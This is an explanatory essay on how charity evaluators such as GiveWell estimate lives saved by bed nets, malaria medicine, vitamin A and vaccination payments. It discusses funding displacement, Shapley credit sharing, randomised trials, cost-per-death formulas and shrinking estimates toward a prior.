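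In Congo, $276 million divided by 92 million nets is $3 per net, but divided by the 46 million additional nets, it is $6. A donor who saw only the $3 figure would think the money bought twice as many additional nets as it did.

The number of additional nets is uncertain. AMF estimated that without its help, the Global Fund and the US government would together have provided $137.1 million, enough for 31 million nets. Subtracting those from 92 million would leave 61 million additional nets, a third more than GiveWell's estimate. Nobody can count the nets that the other funders would have distributed, so later surveys can't settle which figure is right.

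GiveWell's money covers about $60 million of the distribution costs, or roughly 30%. GiveWell expects the Global Fund to pay most of the rest, about $115 million, and the US government to pay a smaller amount, but neither has committed to doing so.

Most of the gap between 92 and 46 million comes from the Global Fund moving its $115 million from buying nets to delivering them, so that money stays in Congo. The Global Fund provided 49% of the money for the previous round of campaigns and GiveWell 36%, but GiveWell will provide about two thirds this time. It worries that other funders may respond by spending less on malaria in Congo, in this round or future ones, which would be displacement in the stricter sense. If that happens, the grant will have added fewer nets there than GiveWell expects, although the other funders' money might protect children somewhere else.

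Displacement also affects matching offers, in which a rich donor promises to give a dollar for every dollar from the public. The blog post *What should “counterfactual donation” mean* (2017) says that the matching money was very likely going to the charity regardless. It argues that if someone offers $50 to AMF in return for a favour and nobody does the favour, giving the money to a similar charity, or to AMF the next day, would break the spirit of the promise, but spending it on restaurant meals would not. By that standard, many matched donations probably have much less effect than donors think.

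### Sharing the credit

Even if nobody's money displaces anyone else's, several people can truthfully claim to have saved the same life. Suppose a charity buys nets and a government delivers them, saving ten people, and neither could have saved anyone without the other. The counterfactual test measures a party's effect by how many fewer people would have survived without its contribution. By that test, the charity and the government each saved ten people. Their claims add up to 20, although they saved only ten people between them.

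Both claims are true, because each describes what would have happened if only one party had withdrawn, but they can't be added together. Each of the 100 donors who gave $60 can claim all 1,000 nets, so their claims total 100,000 nets, although the charity bought only 1,000. If a 101st donor joins, every donor's claim falls to zero, although the charity still buys 1,000 nets.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the result into shares that always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time. If the charity joins first, it adds no survivors and the government then adds ten. If the government joins first, it adds none and the charity then adds ten, so each has an average of five.

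The shares need not be equal. Suppose the government could have saved four people alone with nets it already had. The charity now adds nothing if it joins first and six survivors if it joins second, so its share is three. The government adds four if it joins first and ten if it joins second, so its share is seven. By the counterfactual test, the charity can claim six and the government ten.

Counterfactual claims don't always overlap. In the simplified example of the two funders with $120 million each, suppose either funder alone would have bought and delivered 30 million nets. Each then adds 30 million nets, and their claims add up to the 60 million that households receive. Claims exceed the total when the participants achieve more together than the sum of what each could do alone.

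The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit, but it can be a very bad guide to what to do. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, on which people should judge an act by their portion of the joint result. In his example, as retold in Philosophy Now, four people can rescue a hundred others, but only if all four take part. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. An equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, which is also the Shapley value, so someone who compared shares would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die. Under the counterfactual test, that person would compare 100 lives with 50 and correctly choose to stay.

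Crediting each person with an equal share of the result can also lead people to join an effort that doesn't need them. Kagan describes five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. An equal share is five lives each, which seems to justify the fifth person in staying, even if they could have left to save someone else and the other four would still have saved all 25.

The counterfactual test works well when a donor can treat everyone else's decisions as settled, but it is less reliable when others are still deciding and may reason the same way. If two foundations each assume that the other will pay for a province's nets, each will conclude that its own money would add nothing, and the province may get no nets. The foundations might avoid this by talking to each other, but using Shapley values would not necessarily prevent it.

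A donor choosing where to send $60 needs to know what would change without the gift, while someone dividing credit between partners needs shares that add up to the total. Charities often don't specify which kind of number they are giving in their annual reports. If an additional net saves a child in Congo, GiveWell could count that child, and the Global Fund could count the same child because it paid for the delivery. Adding their totals would count the child twice.

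## What randomised trials measure, and what they leave out

Nobody can count a child in Congo as saved by a mosquito net without evidence that nets save children. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lottery who gets a treatment.

Families who already own nets may be richer, live nearer to a clinic or worry more about malaria than families who don't. If fewer of their children die, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the nets. The lottery prevents these things from influencing who gets a net, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

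The groups should also be alike in their potential outcomes. Take 400,000 children with the malaria risks from the earlier example, 0.5% a year without preventive medicine and 0.25% with it, and suppose the medicine harms nobody. Over a year, it would save 1,000 of them, another 1,000 would die with or without it, and the other 398,000 would live either way. Nobody can tell which child is which. But if researchers choose half of the children at random to get the medicine, each half will contain about 500 children whom it would save and about 500 who would die either way. About 1,000 children will die in the half without the medicine and about 500 in the half with it. The difference is about 500 deaths per 200,000 children, or 0.25 percentage points, which is the average effect of the medicine.

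The split is never perfectly even, and chance would typically move the difference by about 39 deaths. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with their data. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times this chance variation, or about 76 deaths, on either side of the estimate, from 424 to 576 deaths. If researchers ran the same trial many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true average effect.

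The researchers know the average effect quite precisely, but not what the medicine did for any one child. About 500 of the 199,500 survivors in the treated group would have died without it. In the other group, about half of the 1,000 children who died would have lived if they had been given the medicine, but their parents will never know whether their child was one of them.

Because one family's nets can also protect the neighbours, researchers who study prevention often randomise whole villages instead of individual children, but even this may not separate the two groups completely. *The fabric of life* reports that in western Kenya, treated nets also protected people in nearby villages that had not received any, so comparing the two kinds of village underestimates the nets' benefit.

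### Mosquito nets

*Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 Cochrane review by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, pooled five trials with 200,833 participants that compared child deaths with treated nets and with no nets. The trials showed that nets cut child deaths from any cause by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), which amounts to 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children with nets (interval 3.6 to 7.6).

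Researchers who count all deaths don't have to decide which ones malaria caused. That would be difficult where many children die at home without a diagnosis, and also because malaria can weaken a child who then dies of something else.

Lengeler's 2004 review had almost the same result. *Essential interventions for child health* gives it as a 17% reduction, with an interval from 10% to 24%, and *Do insecticide-treated bed nets reduce deaths in children?* (2004) puts the benefit at about 5.5 lives saved per 1,000 children. But every trial in the 2018 review took place between 1987 and 2001, so the agreement between the reviews cannot show whether nets still worked as well in 2018. Many mosquitoes can now survive the insecticide. Pryce and colleagues thought it unclear how much this matters, and did not think it serious enough to lower their confidence in the older trials.

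*African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs and Achieve What the Clinical Trials Predicted* (Eisele and Steketee, 2011) discusses household surveys from several countries in which more nets were associated with substantially fewer child deaths. This gives some reason to think that the result from the trials has carried over to ordinary programmes. But the nets in these surveys were not assigned at random, so the families who had them may have been safer for other reasons.

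Even if nets still cut child deaths by 17%, they probably no longer save 5.6 children in 1,000 each year. A 17% cut saves that many only if about 33 in 1,000 would otherwise die. Where only 13 in 1,000 die, the same percentage would save about 2.2. A donor who uses the number of lives from the old trials instead of the percentage could therefore estimate that nets save more than twice as many children as they do.

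The review also shows why the interval matters. Two trials compared treated nets with untreated ones, and their combined estimate was a one-third reduction in deaths with treated nets. If that figure and the 17% were both exactly right, an untreated net would be worse than no net, raising deaths by about 24%. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the interval for the comparison of treated with untreated nets runs from a 64% reduction in deaths to a 23% increase.

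### A million children in Uttar Pradesh

Vitamin A helps maintain the immune cells that fight infection and the linings of the mouth and gut, which keep germs out. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers in Asia and Africa tested whether high doses would prevent deaths among young children, and most of the large trials found that they did. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2015) cites a 2010 Cochrane review that combined seventeen trials and estimated a 24% reduction in deaths, with an interval from 17% to 31%.

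In 1999 researchers started DEVTA (Deworming and Enhanced Vitamin A), a trial in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, that was larger than all earlier vitamin A trials combined. *Vitamin A supplementation every 6 months with retinol* (Awasthi, Peto and colleagues, 2013) describes how they randomly chose half of 72 administrative blocks, most with more than 100,000 people, to receive vitamin A. Every six months for five years, workers at village child-care centres in those blocks cut open capsules and dripped the oil into children's mouths. Eighteen monitors travelled between villages by motorcycle to record deaths. At any one time, the study covered about a million children aged one to six.

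The monitors recorded 3.01 deaths per centre in the blocks with vitamin A and 3.15 in the others. After adjustment for differences between blocks, the reduction was 4%, with a confidence interval from an 11% reduction to a 3% increase. The result is not statistically significant. Chance could easily have produced it even if the vitamin did nothing, but a 10% reduction would also fit the data. The researchers had planned the trial so that they would almost certainly detect a 20% reduction, and they could rule out one that large.

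The interval is wide for a trial of a million children because researchers randomised only 72 blocks, and children in some blocks were twice as likely to die as children in others. The monitors recorded more than 25,000 deaths at ages one to six, but Awasthi and colleagues calculated that the trial was about as informative as one with 3,000 deaths in which researchers assigned each child separately.

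Sommer, West and Martorell (2013), who had worked on vitamin A for years, did not believe the result. In *Vitamin A supplementation in Indian children*, they doubted that busy village workers with less than half a day's training had reached 86% of children, as the trial's report claimed. In a national survey shortly afterwards, only 6.1% of young children in Uttar Pradesh had received vitamin A in the previous six months. They also pointed out that the trial's researchers had spent less than $1 million over the five years, or at most about 20 cents per child per year.

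Some evidence supported Awasthi and colleagues. Monitors who visited unannounced on or just after treatment days found 99% of centres handing out the capsules. Blood tests showed severe deficiency in 6% of the children tested in the vitamin A blocks and 13% of those tested in the others. However, the children tested were not a random sample and were probably easier to reach than most.

Poor coverage very likely explains part of the gap between DEVTA and the earlier trials, but coverage would have to be extremely poor to explain all of it. If the vitamin cut deaths by 24% among children who took it, the workers would have had to miss five children in six for the overall reduction to be only 4%. Chance is also a poor explanation, because if the true effect had been the same everywhere, a gap this large would have arisen only about one time in a thousand.

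### Two ways to average the same trials

Since DEVTA is so large, the average over all the trials depends heavily on how much weight it gets. The usual method weights each trial by 1/s², where s is the typical chance error in its result. In a "random-effects" average, researchers assume that the true effect differs from place to place, and weight each trial by 1/(s² + τ²), where τ measures how much the effect differs. If τ is large, a huge trial in one place gets little more weight than a medium-sized trial in another, because it is still evidence about only one place.

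The first method gives DEVTA almost ten times the weight of a 1991 trial in Nepal. If true effects vary by about 20% between places, the second gives it only about 1.3 times the weight. Mayo-Wilson, Imdad and colleagues (2013) found a 12% reduction in deaths across all the trials with the first method and 26% with the second. They prefer the second but advise caution about both.

The dispute is partly about what the average is meant to show. If it is meant to describe what happened to the typical child in these trials, DEVTA should get a lot of weight because it included so many of the children. But neither average is enough to predict what will happen in Guinea, because that depends on whether Guinea is more like Uttar Pradesh in 2000 or Nepal in 1990.

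Researchers may also have left disappointing trials unpublished. The statisticians Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek found signs of this, and correcting for it halved the estimated effect. In response, GiveWell's staff kept only the eleven large trials designed to measure deaths, including DEVTA (*Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, podcast recorded in March 2026). Those trials give an average reduction of 19%. A trial of that size would have been hard to hide, and two veterans of the field, West and Martorell, told GiveWell that there were no unpublished ones. They probably know the field as well as anyone, but they are not neutral, since both had signed the letter attacking DEVTA.

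### How an average ages

The table shows the five trials that had most of the weight in the 2010 review, along with DEVTA, using figures that GiveWell collected. The children's ages differ somewhat between trials. A mortality ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer deaths with vitamin A.

| Place and year of publication | Yearly deaths per 1,000 children without vitamin A | Mortality ratio (95% interval) |
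|---|---|---|
| Jumla, Nepal, 1992 | 126 | 0.74 (0.55–0.99) |
| Kassena-Nankana, Ghana, 1993 | 29.9 | 0.81 (0.68–0.98) |
| Sarlahi, Nepal, 1991 | 16.4 | 0.70 (0.56–0.88) |
| Aceh, Indonesia, 1986 | 10.6 | 0.73 (0.54–0.99) |
| Northern Sudan, 1992 | 5.3 | 1.06 (0.82–1.37) |
| Uttar Pradesh, India (DEVTA), 2013 | 5.3 | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) |

The two places with the fewest deaths are the two where vitamin A had no clear effect. Six trials are too few to show why, and the pattern isn't perfect, since the reduction in Jumla was no larger than in Aceh even though Jumla's death rate was twelve times as high. But the pattern fits what researchers know about vitamin A, which seems to prevent deaths mainly from diarrhoea and measles.

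Suppose a vitamin supplement halves deaths from diarrhoea and measles and has no effect on other deaths. In a district where 20 in 1,000 children die each year, 8 of them from diarrhoea or measles, it saves 4 children in 1,000, a 20% reduction in all deaths. Thirty years later, most children have had the measles vaccine and the water is cleaner. Now 10 in 1,000 die each year, one of them from diarrhoea or measles. The supplement still halves deaths from those diseases, but it saves only one child in 2,000, a 5% reduction. A trial from the earlier period would overstate the effect on children living there now, even if it correctly measured the average effect on those who took part.

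GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) adjusts for this. It takes a quarter off the 24% reduction for possible weaknesses in the trials, then cuts the remainder by up to 79% for improvements in children's health. This leaves reductions of about 4% to 12%, depending on the place. By March 2026, GiveWell was starting from 19% and expected reductions of 1% to 11% in the places it models, with a median of 4%.

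Part of the change came from a closer look at how often children got the vitamin. Children in the trials got a dose every five months on average, while those in the programmes that GiveWell funds get one every six months. A dose lasts about four months in the body, so it protects children for four fifths of the time in the trials and two thirds of the time in the programmes. The programmes therefore give about 17% less protection, and GiveWell lowered its estimate by the same amount after a statistical analysis of the trials.

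Deficiency is also less common than it was, though nobody knows by how much. In a 2021 survey in Nigeria, 54% of young children were deficient according to one blood marker and 1.2% according to another. GiveWell now combines both markers, but the experts it consulted couldn't agree on how to weight them, and it is paying for a study to help resolve this.

GiveWell's Stephan Guyenet says the 1% to 11% range is close to DEVTA's interval. The similarity is a bit misleading, because DEVTA's interval shows the uncertainty about one average in one place, while GiveWell's range covers its best guesses for many places. Each of those guesses is also uncertain. In 2024 GiveWell estimated the reduction in Guinea at 6%, but thought there was only a 50% chance that the true figure was between 1% and 9%.

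### Whether to run another trial

Researchers can't tell from old trials and adjustments how well vitamin A works now, so GiveWell has been discussing a new trial with a team at the University of California, San Francisco. The formula in the section on vaccines and nets shows that detecting a 4% cut in a yearly risk of 1.3% would take about 730,000 children per group, even if researchers could assign each child separately. GiveWell thinks there are only a few places where a trial with fewer than a million children in total would be large enough.

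Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, who support giving children vitamin A, argued in 2013 that it "would no longer be ethical" to compare the vitamin with a placebo, and that DEVTA should be the last trial of its kind. They reasoned that if the vitamin saves lives, researchers who withhold it from half of the children are letting some of them die. With 730,000 untreated children and a 4% effect, the expected number is about 380 a year. Those deaths would be just as bad even though no one could tell which children the vitamin would have saved.

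The reply is that conditions have changed since researchers showed that the vitamin saves lives. Doctors generally think it acceptable to withhold a treatment in a trial if experts are unsure whether it is better than the alternative, and some experts now think that countries should stop giving routine vitamin A. *Is routine Vitamin A supplementation still justified for children in Nepal?* (Shrestha, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) raised the question for Nepal, where two of the trials in the table took place. If the vitamin has stopped working in some places, the money spent on it there could save children in another way, but only new evidence would show this.

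This reply is convincing for places where the effect may be close to zero, but much less so where GiveWell expects an 11% effect. A trial would be most feasible where deaths and deficiency are common, but children there are also most likely to need the vitamin. GiveWell already pays for it in many of these places, and Guyenet says GiveWell can't ethically take it away from children who now receive it to create a comparison group. Researchers could instead work somewhere without a campaign, where no one would lose a dose they would otherwise have had. But they would still be leaving children without something they believe would help and could afford to provide.

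As of March 2026, Guyenet thought the prospects for a trial were poor. GiveWell is also considering studies of what happened to child deaths when countries began adding vitamin A to food. Those studies would not require assigning people at random or withholding anything from them, but they would make it harder to rule out other causes of any change in deaths.

### From vaccinations to deaths

The vitamin A researchers counted deaths, but mostly decades ago. A more recent trial in northern Nigeria, which did not measure deaths, tested a programme run by New Incentives, a charity that pays parents to bring their babies for routine vaccinations. At the time, a family received 6,000 naira, or about $15, if their child had all the vaccinations on schedule.

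For *Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Routine Childhood Immunizations in North West Nigeria* (2020), Schneidewind, Łucek and colleagues randomly chose 84 of 167 clinics in three states, and New Incentives offered parents cash at those 84 for having their children vaccinated. The researchers tried to keep the clinics at least 17 kilometres apart, because few parents would travel that far for the money. After more than a year, interviewers visited about 42,000 households and asked about the vaccinations of 5,141 children aged 12 to 16 months.

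Vaccination against tuberculosis was 16 percentage points higher (interval 12 to 21) around the clinics with payments. The increase was 21 points (16 to 26) for the first dose of a vaccine against five diseases including whooping cough, and 14 points (10 to 18) for measles. The increases differed widely between states. For tuberculosis, the increase was about 25 points in Zamfara and Katsina but only 6 in Jigawa, where most children were getting the vaccine anyway.

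The often-quoted rise of 22 points is an adjusted average of the three results, not one of the results themselves. It comes from GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2020). GiveWell averaged the three results to get 17 points, then added about 20% for mistakes in what parents reported and 11% for children who had only some of their doses. It then subtracted 4% because earlier studies of similar payments had led it to expect a smaller effect.

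Correcting for parents' mistakes makes the estimated effect larger, because false reports of vaccination raise the recorded rate most where more children are unvaccinated. Suppose that 48% of children are vaccinated without the payments and 69% with them, and that three in ten parents of unvaccinated children wrongly say that theirs had the vaccine. Interviewers would then record 64% and 78%, so a true gap of 21 points would shrink to about 15. GiveWell has some physical evidence for this. The tuberculosis vaccine usually leaves a scar, and scars were 22 points more common around the clinics with payments, whereas parents' reports showed a rise of only 16 points.

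Vaccination coverage apparently tripled in the areas without payments, and it is still unclear why. Parents' reports suggested that roughly 15% to 25% of children there were vaccinated before the trial and about 60% by the end, but the clinics' own records showed no such increase. The lottery still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, since anything that happened across the region should have affected both.

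The researchers did not measure deaths. They surveyed children who were alive at 12 to 16 months, and a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths would have needed far more of them. To get from vaccinations to lives, GiveWell multiplied the rise in vaccination by two numbers from elsewhere:

0.22 × 0.033 × 0.76 ≈ 0.0055.

The first number is the adjusted result of the trial. The second is the chance that an unvaccinated child in the region dies before age five from a disease the vaccines target. GiveWell took it mainly from estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre that models causes of death, and adjusted them for local conditions. The third is the share of that risk that vaccination removes. It comes largely from trials of the vaccines themselves, and many of those trials took place in other countries.

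Among 1,000 infants, the payments lead to 220 more vaccinated children. About 7.3 of those would have died of the diseases without the vaccines, and the vaccines save 5.5 of them. Only the figure of 220 comes from the lottery in Nigeria. If the increase in vaccination, the risk of death without the vaccines, and the share of those deaths that the vaccines prevent were each a fifth lower, the vaccines would prevent 2.8 deaths, about half as many.

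Multiplying also assumes that the children whose parents respond to the payments face the same risk as other unvaccinated children. Their risk may well be lower, because a family that will go to a clinic for a few dollars may live fairly close to one and might have gone there anyway if the child had become dangerously ill. The children at greatest risk may be those whose parents don't come even when offered payment. If so, the payments save fewer than 5.5 children, even if each of the three numbers is correct.

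GiveWell also concluded that it could no longer assume the trial's average rise of 22 percentage points everywhere, because New Incentives has expanded into states where more children were already vaccinated. GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2024) puts the rise at 9 to 18 points, depending on the state, and lowers the estimate of how much of the risk vaccines remove, from 76% to 50–55%.

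## How expected-value calculations estimate lives saved

The three numbers that GiveWell multiplied for New Incentives give the deaths averted per infant. A donor who also knows the cost per infant can work out what it costs to avert one death. The same calculation works for most programmes that prevent deaths:

cost per death averted = cost per person reached ÷ (change in coverage × risk of death without treatment × proportional reduction in risk).

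Analysts estimate the deaths averted per person reached by multiplying three numbers: the share of people reached who get the treatment only because of the programme, an untreated person's chance of dying from the causes the treatment acts on, and the share of that risk the treatment removes. Suppose a programme spends $10 per child, half of the children would have had the treatment anyway, 1% of untreated children die from those causes, and the treatment prevents 40% of those deaths. The programme averts an expected 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.002 deaths per child, or one death for every $5,000 spent. Analysts then adjust the result for things the formula leaves out, such as displaced funding or protection for neighbours.

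Charities have sometimes counted every net they distribute as a life saved. GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's example of the campaign Nothing But Nets, which told donors that $100 would buy ten nets and save ten lives. That would be true only if every child who got a net would have died without it. The economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that a hundred nets save one child a year and last five years, which works out to $200 per life at $10 a net. Singer points out that even this estimate assumes people use all the nets they receive. GiveWell's current estimate is $5,500 per life saved.

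### Malaria medicine

In places where most malaria cases occur within a few months of the year, health workers give young children a course of preventive medicine each month of that season. In GiveWell's simplified model, the medicine cuts a child's yearly risk of death from 0.5% to 0.25%, so treating a million children prevents 2,500 deaths. A season of medicine costs about $7 per child, or $7 million for a million children, so each death averted costs about $2,800.

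In 2024, GiveWell's full model gave a cost of about $5,000 per life saved. This differs from the simple model's estimate mainly because the full model includes displaced funding and other adjustments. GiveWell's grants from 2022 to 2024 averaged $4,000 per life saved.

GiveWell (2024) works through the calculation for a grant in Nigeria to Malaria Consortium, the charity that runs these campaigns. A monthly course costs $1.37, so $3,000 pays for about 2,189 courses, enough for 498 children at an average of 4.4 courses each per season. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and the older children around them, who don't take it but benefit when the disease spreads less. About 2.9 of those deaths would come during the malaria season, and the medicine prevents 46% of them, or 1.3. GiveWell expects other funders to respond by moving some of their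 money elsewhere, which reduces the estimate from 1.3 lives saved to 1.0. Without this adjustment, the cost per life saved would be about $2,300 instead of $3,000.

The cost per life saved also depends on the place. In GiveWell's records of grants from 2024, it is $3,011 in most of the Nigerian programme, $6,736 in Togo and $9,499 in South Sudan. The cost is higher in South Sudan than in Nigeria because treating a child costs $24.79 rather than $7.29, not because the medicine is less effective. GiveWell expects it to save one life for about every 385 children treated in South Sudan, compared with 413 in Nigeria.

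### How firmly GiveWell knows each input

Some of these numbers are much more uncertain than others. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025) explains a $10.4 million grant for the same medicine and gives a range for most of the inputs. GiveWell thinks each range has a 50% chance of containing the true value.

The medicine costs about $8 per child in Chad, and GiveWell assumes that no child would get it without a campaign, so the change in coverage is 1. The yearly risk of death is 0.48%, 70% of that risk falls in the malaria season, and the medicine removes 79% of the risk during the season. That makes

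$8 ÷ (0.0048 × 0.70 × 0.79) ≈ $3,000 per death averted.

The cost per child, estimated at $7 to $10, is one of the more certain inputs. It comes from the charity's budgets and from household surveys of how many children got the medicine.

The 79% comes from trials, and its range of 71% to 87% may be too narrow. *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication* argues that the trials measured a small effect imprecisely, and that the medicine may work differently without the other interventions that ran alongside it. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) also notes that an observational study of large campaigns found smaller effects than the trials did, and that malaria parasites may become resistant.

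The risk of death is by far the most uncertain input, with a range of 0.1% to 0.8%. GiveWell has two main sources for it, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and a United Nations group that estimates child mortality. They roughly agree on how many children die in Chad, but the UN group attributes more than twice as many of those deaths to malaria. GiveWell believes neither has direct data on what children in Chad die of, and it couldn't find a relevant survey more recent than 2017. It doesn't know which source is better, so it gives them equal weight.

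The risk also includes deaths from other diseases among children weakened by malaria. For Nampula, a province of Mozambique, GiveWell starts with a yearly risk of 0.32% for direct malaria deaths and assumes 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct one, which raises the risk to 0.56%. The assumption about indirect deaths therefore accounts for more than 40% of the total risk.

Assuming the other inputs are right, averting a death in Chad costs about $14,500 if the risk there is 0.1% and about $1,800 if it is 0.8%. GiveWell's range implies roughly a one in four chance that the risk is below 0.1%, and the same chance that it is above 0.8%.

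When the risk of death is uncertain, a donor who wants to save as many children as possible in expectation should average the lives that a fixed sum would save, rather than the cost per life. Suppose the medicine costs $7 per child and halves the risk of death, and that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The cost per death averted is then either $14,000 or about $1,560, and the average of the two is nearly $7,800. But $14,000 would save either one child or nine, which is five on average, or $2,800 per expected life.

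### Paying parents to have children vaccinated

In 2020, GiveWell estimated that New Incentives spent $29,100 for every 1,000 infants and prevented 5.5 deaths among them before age five. That is about $5,300 per death prevented, but GiveWell published a figure of $3,160.

GiveWell got the lower figure, $3,160, by dividing $29,100 by 9.2 instead of by 5.5, the estimated number of deaths before age five averted. The 9.2 is the number of "outcomes as good as averting the death of a child under 5", which includes other benefits. Vaccinated children are also less likely to die after age five and may earn more as adults, and their parents can spend the cash. Averting deaths before age five made up 67% of the benefits in the model, and dividing 5.5 by 0.67 gives 8.2. Smaller adjustments, such as those for herd immunity and the risk of waste, brought the total to 9.2. A donor who took $3,160 as the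 cost of saving a child would overestimate the number of children saved by about two thirds.

To add such different benefits together, GiveWell must assign each a value. In its recent models, averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units of value, and doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year counts as one. These weights draw on the preferences of staff, donors and people similar to those the programmes help. No trial could show that the weights are correct, and a donor who cares only about preventing deaths can reasonably use the $5,300 figure instead of the $3,160 one.

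The estimate has changed a lot since then. GiveWell reduced the 5.5 deaths to 4.9 in December 2021. GiveWell's *New Incentives — Extension of Support in Northern Nigeria (March 2025)* gives new figures for Bauchi, one of the nine states that the grant covers. The programme now costs $19.08 per child reached there, and 78% of those children would have been vaccinated without it, so the change in coverage is 22 percentage points. An unvaccinated child has about a 6.4% chance of dying from the diseases before age five, and the vaccines remove 51% of that risk:

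$19.08 ÷ (0.22 × 0.064 × 0.51) ≈ $2,660 per death averted.

This is half the cost in the 2020 estimate, although the change in coverage is the same. The cost per child is a third lower, but GiveWell counted infants in the area in 2020 and children reached in 2025, so the two costs aren't strictly comparable. The risk of death is nearly twice the 3.3% in the earlier estimate, but that doesn't mean children became more likely to die, because GiveWell had revised its estimates of disease and Bauchi was not one of the states in the trial. GiveWell also lowered its estimate of the share of the risk that vaccines remove, which partly offsets these changes.

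The estimate depends most on the share of children who would be vaccinated without the programme, which GiveWell puts at 66% to 90% in Bauchi. At 90%, only one child in ten is vaccinated because of the programme, and averting a death costs about $5,900, compared with about $1,700 at 66%. Asking mothers at the clinic cannot settle the figure, because a mother may not know whether she would have come without the money.

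The risk of death can matter nearly as much. In *New Incentives — Expansion to Niger and Yobe States (October 2024)*, GiveWell expected the neighbouring programme in Niger state to vaccinate 66,730 additional children and avert 1,119 deaths, or one death averted for every 60 of those children. For Bauchi, it expects one for every 31.

### Current estimates

The table shows GiveWell's latest published averages for its four top charities, covering grants from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell rounds the cost per life up to the nearest $500. The last column is the second figure in each row divided by the first.

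| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved | Deliveries per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child per season | $4,000 | about 570 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | about 920 |
| Payments for vaccination | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 | about 31 |
| Vitamin A | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | about 1,750 |

The vaccination programme looks expensive in the second column because GiveWell counts only infants who would not otherwise have been vaccinated. In *AMA*, Janumpalli (2026), who founded and runs New Incentives, puts its cost at roughly $16 per infant enrolled. Most of those infants would have been vaccinated anyway, so a donor must pay for several enrolments to get one more child vaccinated.

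The cost of saving a life varies widely around each programme's average. In GiveWell's records for 2024, saving a life with vitamin A costs $953 in Niger and $17,271 in Côte d'Ivoire. The estimates also change quickly. In August 2024, GiveWell put the cost for vitamin A in Congo at $5,843 per life. That December, when it used a newer version of its model to assess a further year of funding, its estimate was $2,523. Over the same months, the figure for Adamawa state in Nigeria rose from $6,600 to $9,648. These changes are larger than the differences between the four programmes in the table, so the gap between $3,500 and $5,500 is not a good reason to choose vitamin A over nets. GiveWell doesn't treat the charity with the lowest average cost as the best one to support.

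### Saving the same child twice

Children can take malaria medicine every year until they are five. In the simple model, it saves 2,500 children per million each year, or 12,500 over five years. That total assumes that the medicine saves different children each year, but a frail child saved at age one might need saving again at two, three and four. If the medicine saved the same 2,500 children every year, it would save only 2,500 in total, or 80% fewer than the model predicts. Five years of medicine for a million children costs $35 million, so the cost per child saved would be $14,000 instead of $2,800.

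GiveWell concluded in 2024 that the usual assumption overstates the number of children saved by only about 10%. One reason is that malaria is most dangerous to the youngest children, so most of the benefit comes in the first two years. The other is that the children at greatest risk are partly different each year. A road-safety campaign that prevents fatal crashes for several years will probably save different people each year, because crashes are largely a matter of chance. Insulin for type 1 diabetes saves mostly the same people repeatedly. Malaria falls between the two, because poverty and genes stay much the same from year to year, while outbreaks shift location and clinics run out of medicine at different times.

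GiveWell needed to estimate how likely a child saved by the medicine would be to die the following year without it. Since nobody can identify the saved children, GiveWell used children who had recently left hospital after a dangerous illness as a stand-in.

In a Kenyan study of young children who had been in hospital with severe anaemia, 9.3% died within a year of going home, compared with GiveWell's estimate of 0.35% for young children in general. Based on this and similar studies, GiveWell assumed that a child saved by the medicine in the first year would, without it, be about 40 times as likely as other children to die in the second. If so, about 20% of the children saved in the second year had also been saved in the first.

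| Year | Risk of death without medicine | Deaths averted per million | Children newly saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13% | 5,654 | 5,654 |
| 2 | 0.74% | about 3,680 | 2,947 |
| 3 | 0.35% | about 1,730 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 0.18% | about 900 | 722 |
| 5 | 0.10% | about 530 | 420 |

The third column still adds up to about 12,500, but the fourth adds up to about 11,100, which raises the cost per child saved from $2,800 to about $3,100. If the overlap is 40% instead of 20%, the fourth column's total falls to about 9,800.

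The children from the hospital are an imperfect substitute for the children GiveWell wanted to study. Some may have become partly immune to malaria by surviving it, which would make them safer. Others may have gone home before fully recovering, or with lasting damage from severe malaria. GiveWell doesn't know which of these matters more.

Some trials stopped giving children preventive medicine before they turned five. If the medicine had only postponed deaths, many of the children should have died soon after it stopped. Most of these trials found no rebound in deaths, but many were too small to detect one. A study that followed children for 22 years found that about 85% of those who had always slept under nets when they were very young survived to the end of the study, compared with about 70% of those who never had. The families chose whether to use nets, so the nets may not explain all of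 that gap, but the study found no sign that they had merely delayed deaths until later childhood.

### Pulling uncertain estimates towards a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against relying directly on such calculations. He argued that a rough estimate far above what is normal is more likely to be too high than too low. He was replying to donors who accepted that their estimates were rough, but thought this didn't matter if they were as likely to be too low as too high.

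He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A website that ranks beers accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all with the site's average score of 3.66. The same adjustment would lower the first restaurant's score to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

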